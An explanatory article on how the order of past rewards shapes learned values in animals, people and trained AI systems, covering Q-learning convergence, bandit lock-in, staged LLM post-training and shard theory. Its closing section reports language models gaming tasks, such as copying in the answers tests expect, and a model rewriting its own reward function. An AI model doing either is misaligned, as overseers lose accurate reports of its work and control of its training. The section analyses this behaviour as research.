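# Path dependence in learned preferences: whether values formed by past rewards are a stable basis for choice

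## Reward, learned value and choice

Path dependence in learned preferences is the influence that the order of past rewards has on what a learner values now. For example, two people who have had the same good and bad meals at a restaurant may rate it quite differently if one had the good meals first and the other had the bad ones first. Psychologists study path dependence in people and animals, whose tastes and habits form through past rewards, and computer scientists study it in programs trained with numerical rewards. Economists and philosophers ask what it means for choice, since anyone who decides by present values relies on the history that produced them. Researchers disagree about whether such differences last, and about how much they matter if they do.

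A *reward* is a signal that makes the behaviour that led to it more or less likely when the learner acts again. Food is a reward for a hungry rat, and a number can be one for an artificial agent. A painful outcome or a loss counts as a negative reward. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Learned value* is the worth the learner attaches to an option, object or outcome because of past rewards.

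Reward and learned value are distinct but easily confused. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, train simulated agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, with a reward of +1 on arrival and a small penalty for every other step. An agent that earned its rewards at red crosses could have come to value crosses, redness, or both, and the rewards alone do not show which. Brown and Young therefore place each trained agent in mazes with two objects, a hundred times for each pair, and count how often it reaches each object first. Experimenters do not observe a learned value directly but infer it from choices like these.

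Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward, defines the value of an option as the future reward a learner can expect from it, usually with distant rewards counting for less. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) accordingly describes a learner's value function as a representation of expected future reward. This representation can be wrong, because the learner has to estimate future reward from the rewards it has already received. If the estimate were always correct, two learners with the same policy and the same prospects would hold the same values, whatever order their rewards had come in. The question of path dependence arises because the estimate can differ from the reward the learner should expect.

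### A worked example

Let V be a learner's estimate of what one option pays, and let r be the reward that has just arrived. A standard learning rule moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward:

V ← V + a(r − V)

The prediction error, r − V, is the amount by which the reward r exceeds or falls short of the estimate V. The learning rate a, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. For example, suppose two learners with a = 0.5 both start at V = 0 and receive the same four rewards in opposite orders.

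| Rewards, in order | V after the 1st | after the 2nd | after the 3rd | after the 4th | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Each learner has received two rewards of 1 and two of 0, but one now values the option about four times as highly as the other because the rule gives more weight to recent rewards. The last reward counts for a half, the one before it for a quarter, then an eighth and a sixteenth, and the remaining sixteenth stays with the starting value of 0. A learner that kept a plain average would arrive at 0.5 in either case. The same rule gives a plain average if a shrinks with experience, from 1 for the first reward to 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A constant value of a is useful when an option's rewards drift over time, because old rewards are then a poor guide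 to new ones and a learner that weights them all equally is slow to adjust. Giving recent rewards more weight helps the learner keep up with such changes, but it also makes the learned value depend on the order of the rewards.

If both learners then receive the same ten rewards, the gap between their estimates falls from 0.56 to about 0.0005, whatever those rewards are. This is because each update adds the same amount to both estimates and halves the gap. With a slower learning rate, the gap starts smaller but lasts longer. At a = 0.1, the first four rewards leave the estimates at 0.15 and 0.19, and ten shared rewards shrink the gap only from 0.036 to 0.013, which is over twenty times the gap left at the faster rate.

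The order of rewards affects these learners' values at first, but the effect fades. However, these learners take whatever reward comes, and a learner that can choose may not. Suppose that each can switch to another option that always pays 0.5. The learner at 0.75 stays where it is. The learner at 0.19 switches, so it never receives the ten shared rewards. This is how a learning trap begins. A learner avoids an option after bad early results and so never gathers the evidence that would correct its low estimate. Convergence theorems, which prove that learned values end up correct, exclude this case by requiring that the learner keep trying every action.

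### Order, history and persistence

People often use "path dependence" to mean only that history matters. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, argues that this use has made the term less precise, and offers stricter definitions. A process is path-dependent if its next outcome can depend on the order of past events. If the outcome depends only on which events occurred, Page calls the process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path". The learner that keeps a plain average is phat-dependent. The learner with the fixed rate ends up with different values when the same experiences come in a different order, so it is path-dependent in the sense that matters for preferences.

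Page also distinguishes history that affects the next outcome from history that affects the long run. In one example, an urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of maroon balls may settle at any value, and the early draws strongly influence which. The odds on the next draw depend on how many balls of each colour have been drawn so far, but not on their order. For the fixed-rate learner, by contrast, the order of rewards affects the current estimate, but early rewards have no effect in the long run. A finding that order matters shortly after learning is therefore weak evidence that it matters permanently.

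A learned value has *persistence* if it remains after the rewards that formed it stop or change. Persistence can occur without path dependence. For example, every learner in a group may keep an old habit regardless of the order in which the rewards arrived.

### Changes in value and changes in belief

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) divides a decision into two components. The transition function represents beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes, and the reward function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In Rigoli's illustration, opening the fridge leads to chocolate with probability 0.9 and chocolate has a value of 10, so opening the fridge is worth 9. That figure drops to 4.5 if either the probability or the value of chocolate halves. A man who no longer goes to the fridge for chocolate may have discovered that there is none left, or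 he may have stopped liking it. His behaviour may look the same in both cases, but only the second is a *preference change*, a change in what he wants rather than in what he believes.

To tell the two apart, experimenters change the value of an outcome without changing the action that leads to it. Rigoli describes one such experiment, which Balleine published in 1992. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and one group then ate its fill. When the lever no longer delivered anything, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They had only encountered this food while hungry, so they still attached the old value to it. Once presses produced food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials, so a little new experience was enough to correct a value formed under different circumstances.

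A second experiment found that learned value was more persistent. Learning rules pass value back from a reward to whatever reliably comes before it; in de Font-Reaulx's example, a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese comes to value the sound. In a 2005 study that Rigoli treats as decisive, Parkinson and colleagues first paired a cue with sugar water. They then paired the sugar water with a chemical that causes sickness, so that the rats no longer wanted it, and finally gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no food. The rats kept pressing the lever, which they should not have done if they valued the cue only as a sign of sugar. Rigoli concludes that the rats had come to value the cue for itself. The experiment shows that the cue's value outlasted the sugar's, but not that it lasts indefinitely.

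De Font-Reaulx draws the line between value and belief differently. On his account, the mind tries to estimate a hidden quantity, "basic value", and reward signals are evidence about it, much as signals from the retina are evidence of how far away an object is. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, because their estimate of its basic value has fallen even though the basic value itself hasn't changed. Every shift in learned value is then closer to a change of belief, and the rats' attachment to the cue would presumably count as an uncorrected estimate. Lever presses alone are unlikely to decide between the two accounts. The difference still matters, because a value that is strong because of the order of past rewards looks like an error on de Font-Reaulx's account, but on Rigoli's it may simply be what the learner now wants.

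### Training in stages

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it by adjusting the weights slightly over many examples or rewards, usually in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. A language model first learns to predict text. The training after that is called *post-training*, and it commonly uses three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores a group of sampled answers against each other.

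*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model has trained on, gives an example of staged training with the open model Olmo 3. The SFT stage makes two passes over a set of example answers. DPO then starts from an SFT model and makes one pass over preference pairs. GRPO starts from a DPO model and runs for 450 steps, with eight sampled answers in each group. Brown and Young point out that some training stages are explicitly meant to shape the values a system will act on.

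*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, gives practical reasons for the usual order of training stages. It recommends imitation first because imitation takes few resources and because reinforcement learning has nothing to grade until the model can produce a valid attempt. Training on preference pairs comes next, to establish taste and safety before the pressure for task reward begins; otherwise, reinforcement learning will weaken politeness or a guardrail to gain a few points of completion rate. Reinforcement learning comes last because it is the most resource-intensive and fragile stage. The guide doesn't use the term "path dependence", but its advice makes sense only if preferences that a model acquires early at least partly survive later training.

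Staged training also makes it hard to tell from the finished model which stage gave it a particular value, because each stage builds on the last. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing five training paths built from the same three methods, including SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, and SFT followed by GRPO and then DPO. The paper also describes how one stage could limit the next. GRPO trains a model using differences in reward among the model's own answers. If earlier training has left the model giving the same answer nearly every time, the sampled answers earn nearly the same reward and GRPO has little to train on. DPO avoids this problem because its pairs of answers do not depend on how varied the model's own answers are. A model in GRPO training thus resembles the learner in the worked example that could switch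 options more than the one that took whatever it was given.

### Three questions and three views

Judging whether learned values are a stable basis for choice involves three questions: whether the order of rewards still matters after later experience, whether choices based on present values earn the most reward later, and whether learned values hold when the rewards or the training change. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The fixed-rate learner soon forgets the order of its early rewards, but its values hold only as long as the rewards do. A learner whose values never changed would be perfectly stable, but it would keep choosing an option long after that option stopped giving rewards.

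Three views differ on whether the order of past rewards matters, how stable the resulting values are, and whether acting on them earns the most reward. In the first view, order has only a temporary effect. A learner that keeps sampling its options arrives at accurate values whatever came first, earns the most reward by acting on them, and revises them when rewards change. In the second view, rewards leave lasting values that guide later choices, so order can have a permanent effect. These values can persist when rewards change, and acting on them may or may not earn the most reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, applies the idea behind this view to artificial agents: reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and the trained agent does not come to value the reward signal for its own sake. In the third view, people construct many of their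 preferences at the moment of choice. Past order then matters because it affects what comes to mind, less of a person's preference is a stored value that could stay stable, and the reward from a choice depends partly on how the options happen to be presented.

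## The view that the order of rewards stops mattering

The main support for this view is a theorem about artificial learners. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that, under certain conditions, a simple program will eventually value every action correctly, whatever rewards it received first. Similar results hold for some other learners, including some that train language models, and a less formal argument extends the view to people. The theorems depend on their conditions, though, and most real learners meet only some of them.

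### The Q-learning theorem

Q-learning is a rule for valuing actions when an action brings a reward now and also affects which situation the learner faces next. Let Q(s, c) be the learner's estimate of all the future reward it can earn by taking action c in situation s. Suppose the action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′. The learner then updates its estimate:

Q(s, c) ← Q(s, c) + a(r + g · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, c))

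This is the rule from the worked example, except that, besides the reward r, the learner counts the value of the best action it knows of in s′, multiplied by a discount factor g between 0 and 1. By the theorem, every estimate converges to the true value with probability 1. There is only one set of true values, even when several policies are equally good, so two learners in the same world end up with the same values wherever they started.

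The number of situations and actions must be finite, and rewards must have an upper limit. An action's average reward and its chances of leading to each next situation must also stay the same, so that the estimates have fixed values to approach. If a food source dries up, for example, its past rewards reflect conditions that no longer hold.

The learner also has to try every action in every situation infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition and admit that it is a strong one, but they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. It doesn't matter how the learner chooses its actions as long as it never stops trying any of them, because the update uses the best action available in s′ rather than the one the learner will actually take. Other learners update from the policy they are following, including its mistakes. Singh et al. point out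 that a convergence proof for these learners has to specify more about how they explore.

The learning rates for each action have to shrink, but not too fast. They must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements. The first requirement lets the learner overcome any starting point. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on violate it, and a learner that used them to estimate the reward from a single option would give half the weight to its starting value forever. The second requirement makes chance variation in the rewards average out. A constant rate violates it, so the fixed-rate learner's estimates in the worked example never settle when rewards vary.

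Finally, the learner has to store its values in a table, with a separate entry for each action in each situation. Watkins and Dayan note that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other ways of storing values. A neural network instead uses the same weights to compute values for many situations, so a reward in one situation also changes its values in others.

The proof uses an imaginary card game that helps to explain why the order of rewards stops mattering. Each experience is written on a card in a deck, with the newest on top and the learner's starting estimates at the bottom. To replay an action, a player looks down the deck for the first card that records that action in that situation, then flips a coin whose chance of heads is the learning rate used at the time. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the situation that followed, and continues with only the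 older cards. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. The learner's current estimates exactly equal the best possible average scores in this game. In a short deck, the player soon reaches the starting estimates, and the position of each card can matter a lot. As the deck grows, the chance of reaching the oldest cards within any given number of moves falls towards zero, and the replayed rewards come to match the real averages.

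The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. In the simplest case, a single action always gives the same reward and leads back to the same situation. With a discount factor of 0.9 and learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the learner needs about 1,500 tries to halve its initial error and about 1.5 million to halve it again. Progress is slow because the target for each new estimate includes nine-tenths of the old one. Larger learning rates would speed this up, but the example shows that values certain to converge can still reflect their starting point for longer than any animal lives.

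### Learners that repeat what has paid

Some learners become more likely to repeat whatever has brought rewards, without estimating how much reward each option gives per choice. The economists Erev and Roth proposed a model in which a learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to the total reward it has received from that option.

Suppose there are two options, A and B, that always pay 1, and the learner starts with a credit of 1 for each. This is the urn Page describes, known as a Pólya urn, with options in place of colours. Any particular series of n choices that includes A exactly k times has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such series, so every k from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). In the long run, A's share of the choices is therefore equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The first choice affects that share most. If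 it is A, the expected long-run share of A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas the 101st choice moves it by less than one percentage point.

Early luck thus decides between equally good options, and its effect is permanent. Someone who holds that order stops mattering can accept this, because the learner earns the same reward whichever option it comes to favour. The urn formula depends only on how often the learner chose each option, and the same formula describes a learner that started with a fixed probability of choosing A, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and never learned anything. An observer who saw only one learner's choices therefore could not tell whether its preference was there from the start or came from its first few rewards.

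When one option gives a higher average reward, the learner comes to choose it almost always. In *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, Beggs (2005) proves that when every player in a game uses the Erev and Roth rule, the rule eliminates dominated strategies, which are those that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. For a learner choosing alone, the dominated strategy is the option with the lower average reward.

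But early luck can delay this for a long time. Suppose A gives a reward of 2 and B gives a reward of 1, and the learner again starts with a credit of 1 for each. On the average path, it takes about 48 choices to reach the point where it chooses A nine times out of ten. But one learner in eleven will choose B in all of its first ten choices. If it then follows the average path, it needs about 170 more choices before it is as likely to choose A as B, and about 6,000 before it chooses A nine times out of ten. The order of the early rewards stops mattering eventually, but it can still affect a learner that makes only a few hundred choices.

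A small change to the rule can make a bad start permanent. In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) study a learner that stores only its probability of choosing each option. If the chosen option gives a reward, the learner moves that option's probability a fraction *a* of the way towards 1. Otherwise nothing changes. Psychologists and engineers had used this rule for decades, and Lamberton and colleagues apply it to investors who divide a fund between two traders without knowing which is better.

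They prove that if a is constant, the learner has a positive probability of settling permanently on the worse option. This probability is at least (1 − x)^(1/pa), where x is the learner's initial probability of choosing the better option and p is the probability that the worse option gives a reward. For example, suppose the better option gives a reward three times in four, the worse one does so half the time, and a is 0.2. A learner that is initially equally likely to choose either option has at least a one in a thousand chance of getting stuck on the worse one. If its first ten rewards all come from the worse option, its probability of choosing the better one falls to about 0.05, and its chance of getting stuck rises to at least 58%.

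The learner gets stuck because it stops exploring. Each reward from the worse option makes the better one less likely to be tried. In the example, if the learner kept choosing the worse option after those ten rewards, its chances of trying the better one would add up to only about one half over the rest of its life. This violates the condition that Watkins and Dayan consider most important. The learner can get stuck even if a meets both of their conditions on learning rates, as it does when it shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/4), where n is the number of choices made.

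Lamberton and colleagues also show that the learner always finds the better option if a is 1/(n + 1) after n choices. The Pólya urn is a special case of their rule with this shrinking a, in which both options always give a reward. If a is constant but small, the learner is unlikely to get stuck on the worse option. In the example with reward probabilities of three in four and one in two, an undecided learner with a = 0.001 has at most a 0.6% chance of getting stuck.

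A constant learning rate therefore has opposite effects in different learners. For the fixed-rate learner in the worked example, the order of early rewards stops mattering because the learner keeps receiving new ones, whatever its estimate. The learner studied by Lamberton and colleagues applies the same kind of update to its probability of choosing, so early rewards determine which new ones it will receive. Reinforcement learning in post-training also changes the probabilities of a model's answers directly, so this result is probably a better guide to it than the Q-learning theorem. The small steps developers use make such lock-in less likely but do not rule it out.

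### Reward as evidence

A second argument for the view treats rewards as evidence of what de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. If the mind estimated basic value by Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs given evidence, the order of rewards would often not matter even in the short run.

Suppose a learner believes that an option gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and initially considers every probability equally likely. After k rewards of 1 in n tries, it should estimate the probability of a 1 on the next try as (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 move its estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.75, 0.6 and back to 0.5. The rewards 0, 0, 1, 1 move it from 0.5 to 0.33, 0.25, 0.4 and back to 0.5. The final estimates agree because the learner multiplies the probabilities of the separate rewards, and multiplication gives the same result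 in any order. Statisticians call evidence *exchangeable* when every ordering of it is equally probable, and a Bayesian learner ignores the order of exchangeable evidence.

Treating reward as evidence also lets a learner correct a value without any new reward. For example, a woman who finds a soup bland may later discover that she was coming down with a cold. The cold explains the bland taste, so she has less reason to think she dislikes the soup and should raise her estimate of it before she tastes it again. Her estimate should end up the same whether she learns about the cold before or after the meal. A learner that only averages its rewards would keep its low estimate until it had eaten the soup several more times.

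The argument has two weak points. The first is that exchangeability depends on what the learner believes about the world. If a restaurant's cooking can change over time, two bad meals followed by two good ones suggest that it has improved, and a diner should rate it higher than if the good meals had come first. Sensitivity to order is then an error only if the learner gives recent rewards more weight than the rate of change justifies.

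The second is that a Bayesian learner can also stop collecting evidence. Suppose the learner above can switch to another option that always pays 0.5, and always chooses whichever option currently looks better, staying put if they tie. If its rewards would arrive in the order 1, 1, 0, 0, it stays for all four. If the order would be 0, 0, 1, 1, it leaves after the first, with an estimate of 0.33, and never sees the two payments that would have raised its estimate again. A more patient learner would accept a few bad results to find out more, but it too may reasonably give up at some point. Bayesian updating therefore does not ensure that learners with different histories get the same evidence, even though the order of the evidence they do get doesn't affect their estimates.

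People may also have no fixed values for the estimates to converge on, though they often talk as if they do. Someone who says she thought she wanted to be a lawyer but found out she didn't is describing a mistaken belief about her own values. But someone who says religion used to be the centre of his life is usually describing a change in his values, not a mistake about them. A mind with no fixed values could also reason as though it had some to discover, and it would update its estimates in the same way.

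Even if fixed values exist, rewards may not be enough to identify them. Suppose two people both enjoy gambling. One takes the enjoyment as a sign that gambling is worthwhile for her, and the other sees it as a quirk of his brain, not as evidence of what he values. Further enjoyment fits both interpretations equally well. If the two never agree, it is because they started with different assumptions, which need not have come from the order of their rewards. This is a problem for the claim that values converge, but it doesn't show that order matters.

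### A lifetime of new experience

The theorems require endless exploration, which no one lives long enough to do, but defenders of this view argue that ordinary life provides enough. They think people keep learning and, at each age, drift towards whatever their innate sources of reward favour in their current surroundings, rather than keeping the patterns of thought and behaviour they learned as children. Over several decades, they point out, most people move house, change jobs, fall in love and make new friends. Each change leads people to try new things, including things their upbringing had hidden from them or made unattractive. They therefore have many chances to discover what suits them, even if they started out badly.

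This view fits the finding from twin studies that parenting has little lasting effect on adult personality. If people differ in what they innately find rewarding, and each eventually finds what suits them, then genes will partly predict how adults differ, even though people learn their preferences through experience. The view also fits large changes in adult behaviour and opinion. Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage in the 1990s and most now support it, and people who grew up without mobile phones now rely on them. But some of the change in opinion comes from younger people replacing older ones. The rest shows only that adults can revise their values, not that people with different histories end up with the same ones.

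A related argument is that parents control less of a child's reward than the first view assumes. Parents praise a child only a few times a day, and only for what they notice, and some children find praise embarrassing. But a child who enjoys thinking defiant thoughts gets that reward immediately and every time. So even the values a child forms at home may not be the ones the parents tried to instil.

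The defenders accept that some learned responses persist, such as childhood phobias and regional accents. A phobia fits the theory well because it is a learning trap, in which a person who is afraid of dogs avoids them and so never has the harmless encounters that would reduce the fear. An accent is different, because people use theirs every day and constantly hear others. It may persist because adults find new speech sounds hard to learn, which in terms of the theorem would mean that the learning rate had shrunk too fast. An accent is more a habit than a value, but values could persist for the same reason.

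How much people explore also depends on the kind of preference. Most people try hundreds of foods and can easily correct a bad first impression of one. Few try more than a handful of careers or religions, and each choice changes whom they meet and what they find out about next. Even if nothing prevents someone from reaching a very different life that would suit them better, getting there could take longer than they have. The argument from ordinary experience is therefore much more convincing for food than for careers.

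### Preference training in any order

In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) study language models trained on pairs of better and worse answers, as in DPO. They prove that if a model trains on several data sources one after another, and each stage reaches its exact optimum, the finished model is the same whatever the order of the sources. They wanted to measure how much each source contributes to the model's behaviour.

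The proof relies on what these methods measure. DPO and similar methods do not directly score how likely a model is to give an answer. They score how far its probability has moved from that of a reference model, and they compare this movement for the better and the worse answer. In the procedure that Tamine and colleagues study, the reference at each stage is the model that the previous stage produced. Each data source i therefore adds a fixed amount, f_i(x, y), to the log-probability of answer y to prompt x, whatever the model was like before. After training on all the sources, the probability of an answer is proportional to

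π₀(y | x) · exp(f₁(x, y) + f₂(x, y) + …)

where π₀ is the model before any of this training. The sum is the same in any order. For example, suppose that a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. One source makes the first answer four times as likely relative to the second, and another source makes the second answer twice as likely relative to the first. The model ends up favouring the first answer by two to one, whichever source comes first.

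This result depends on updating the reference at each stage. If every stage used the original model as its reference and reached its exact optimum, the last stage would erase the effect of all the others, and the final model would depend only on which stage came last. Whether the order of training matters can therefore depend on a technical choice unrelated to the content of the data.

The other conditions resemble those of the Q-learning theorem. The model must be able to represent the ideal solution at every stage, as a table could. Each source must also determine the relative scores of all possible answers to a prompt. Real data contain only a few of the answers a model could give, and the rest are like actions a learner has never tried. Training still changes the probabilities of these missing answers, because the same weights produce all answers, but the data do not determine how those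 probabilities change.

Tamine and colleagues therefore tested how far real training departs from the ideal. They divided UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored answers, into nine sources by the origin of their prompts. They then trained four small models, the smallest with 135 million parameters, on sets of three, six or nine sources, using each set in three orders. On 512 pairs of answers kept out of training, they measured how strongly each trained model favoured the better answer and how much this varied between orders. For comparison, they repeated one order three times, changing only the random seed.

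In every case, changing the order made at most twice as much difference as changing the seed. The main experiments used IPO, a close relative of DPO, and DPO gave similar results on two of the models. Tamine and colleagues also used the smallest model to compare training in sequence with training on all the data at once. The two methods produced different rankings of the answers in 1.3% of pairs with three sources and 3.0% with nine.

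These results suggest that the order of similar preference data has little effect on small models. Tamine and colleagues do not claim that the effect is zero, and a difference of up to twice the ordinary variation is large enough to allow for a real effect. The nine sources also came from a single collection, and the better answer was always the one with the highest score. The sources probably agreed about most of what makes an answer good, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a later stage rewards what an earlier one discouraged. It also doesn't cover changes of method, such as a switch from DPO to GRPO.

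## The view that rewards leave lasting values and choice follows them

The convergence theorems require endless exploration, but a robot that tried every action even once would probably soon destroy itself. In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, an account of how values form in learners that explore much less. According to the theory, reward strengthens whatever the learner was thinking and doing shortly before the reward arrived. This gives the learner values, which it acts on instead of working out which action will bring the most reward.

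### How rewards become values

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a researcher, describes shards as influences on decisions that form through reward and become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. Her movements are more or less random at first, but when one happens to bring juice to her mouth, the sugar triggers an innate reward circuit. This circuit can detect sugar, but it can't recognise a juice pouch or tell which of her thoughts led to the juice. It therefore strengthens most of what the rest of her brain was doing just beforehand. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, suggests that the circuit might reinforce every computation that began in the last 30 seconds. The reinforced computations then become more likely to run in similar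 situations.

When a baby grabs a pouch of juice and drinks from it, the reward may strengthen a kick of the leg along with the grab. Later rewards build on the grab but not the kick, because grabbing at a visible pouch reliably leads to juice and kicking doesn't. Other behaviour is gradually added. If she cries and an adult moves the pouch within reach, she grabs it, and the reward strengthens the crying too. Later she learns to crawl towards a pouch that she can see, and then to look for one that she can't, which requires some idea of where the adults keep them. By now she values juice itself, whereas at first she only reacted to a certain colour and shape. Pope and Turner describe the juice shard as "bidding" for plans that involve drinking juice, meaning that seeing or thinking of juice makes her more likely to choose those plans.

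On this view, more abstract values, such as friendship, form in the same way. In CHAI's example, someone finds it rewarding to see a friend smile, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these rewards, friendship affects the person's decisions whenever something brings it to mind.

### Why the order of rewards matters

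Reward can only strengthen computations that are running when it arrives, and a person's existing values help determine which ones are running. Suppose a man and a woman eat pizza together. He came for the company, and she came for the pleasure of eating pizza. The taste may be equally rewarding for both, but it strengthens his interest in friends and her interest in pleasure. The learners in the worked example could not differ in this way, because they stored only a number for each option. If shard theory is right, two people can receive the same rewards for the same actions and still come to want different things.

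On this view, values depend on the order in which rewards come. Suppose one twin makes close friends and then takes up the piano, while her sister takes up the piano first. The first twin often thinks about her friends while she plays, so praise for her playing strengthens her wish to perform with them. Her sister may come to value getting a piece exactly right, and later look for friends who care about music. Both have had friends, lessons and praise, but they may end up valuing them for different reasons.

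People's current values also affect which rewards they receive next. In the overview's example, a student who dislikes her own selfish streak turns down a prestigious law school because she expects life there to reinforce it. Most people likewise avoid heroin even though they know how rewarding it would be. Avoiding heroin isn't a learning trap, because people may estimate the reward accurately and refuse the drug for that reason.

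Pope and Turner allow that some values may not depend on the order of rewards. Nearly all babies like sugar and rely on adults, and such shared conditions may give most people some of the same values and biases whatever happens to them later. Shard theory cannot yet predict which values will depend on order. According to the overview, predicting particular values from particular rewards remains to be done, and the attempt will probably fail.

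### Choosing without forecasting reward

Turner applies this view to trained machines in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reinforcement learning will not usually produce reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting a reward without completing its task to completing the task without a reward.

Suppose an engineer trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen computations about rubbish and bins, because those are running at the time. The robot later discovers that the button changes its future behaviour, and that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason for it to do so, because that would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would end up neglecting the rubbish, which is what it cares about.

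By its own standards, the robot makes no mistake when it doesn't hold the button down, and neither does a person who avoids heroin. An engineer who judged the robot by its total reward would call its choice a failure, since holding the button down would have earned far more. But some choices that earn little reward are mistakes even by the chooser's own standards, as when the full rats in Balleine's experiment pressed a lever for food they turned out not to want.

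One argument against Turner is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's bin is the only red object in the room, training also selects for approaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. This reply shows that an agent need not come to want reward, but it still might, because training could also select for an interest in reward.

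Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake. He suspects that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. But he claims that reward will usually be a secondary value, because agents learn to care about other things first.

### Objections

Some programs clearly do aim at reward. AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, is rewarded for winning, and it simulates future moves and favours those most likely to lead to a win. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly and do not give the agent an explicit model of the world. GRPO is one of these methods, so the claim still covers much of post-training. Critics reply that an agent trained by such a method can learn to model the world and plan on its own, so the argument fails even with this restriction.

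In one task, a learner chooses between two options, one of which pays much more often, and occasionally the two swap payoff rates. A simple network with no memory learns to choose the left option if that one pays more often, and continues to choose it after a swap. Further training undoes the habit only slowly. A network trained by the same method, but given a record of its recent choices and rewards, can learn to treat a run of failures as a sign that the options have swapped. It then changes its choice without any change in its weights. If the better option pays four times in five, the worse one pays once in five, and there is a 1% chance of a swap before each choice, the best rule following a long run of successes is to switch after three failures in a row.

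The first network has a persistent preference for the left option, but the second prefers whichever option seems likely to bring reward. The second network behaves much like a reward optimiser, even though nobody designed it to forecast reward. Shard theory can explain this, because reward strengthened the computations that tracked the better option. But those computations produce a forecast of reward, and Turner said choice would not usually depend on such a forecast.

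Other critics object that shard theory describes only one way people learn. People also imitate others and follow advice, and they probably get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from what others tell them. Someone who has never had a bad experience with juice may refuse it because of an article about sugar. Shard theory can treat this as a conflict between valuing health and valuing juice. The overview similarly explains why a heavy drinker stays away from bars but relapses when something reminds him of alcohol.

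The overview acknowledges that one kind of learning is harder to explain. As people get older, they become better at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. A circuit that reinforces whatever was active in the last 30 seconds can't do this. The woman who raises her opinion of a soup after learning that she had a cold is correcting a value in a similar way, so the problem also arises in everyday judgments.

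Shard theory also assumes that the cortex, the outer part of the brain, starts in a random state, and that genes influence values mainly through simple reward circuits. Critics point out that many biases and values are partly heritable, but the assumption allows for this, because genes that make sugar or company more rewarding would also make values heritable. The twin studies are a bigger problem, because if early rewards had lasting effects, growing up in the same home should make adults' personalities more alike than those studies found. Defenders could reply that the rewards that matter are mostly ones siblings do not share, such as those from different friends.

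Those who think a lifetime of experience corrects early values would add that rewards never stop changing those values. Shard theory allows for this too, but it predicts that correction will be slow where people's values lead them to avoid the rewards that would change them. The two views therefore differ more about how much people control their own experience than about how learning works.

### Turner's reassessment

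By 2025, language models were often exploiting flaws in the tasks developers set them. Many people took this "reward hacking" as evidence against Turner's essay. He replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In reward optimisation, an agent tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. In specification gaming, an agent finds an unintended way to score well on a badly specified task, as when a model asked to write a program copies in the answers that the tests expect. Turner argues that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, and that his essay was only about reward optimisation.

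In support, Turner cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at and then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of trials. This is some evidence for Turner's view, but a model might also leave its reward function alone because it never considers changing it.

The distinction makes the theory harder to test, because the same act can have either motive. A model might copy in the expected answers because it has learned to make tests pass, or because it expects a reward for doing so. Turner notes that the model's written reasoning may not show which motive it has. If it writes "to get higher reward", it could be using the phrase as shorthand for doing well or repeating text about AI. It could also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

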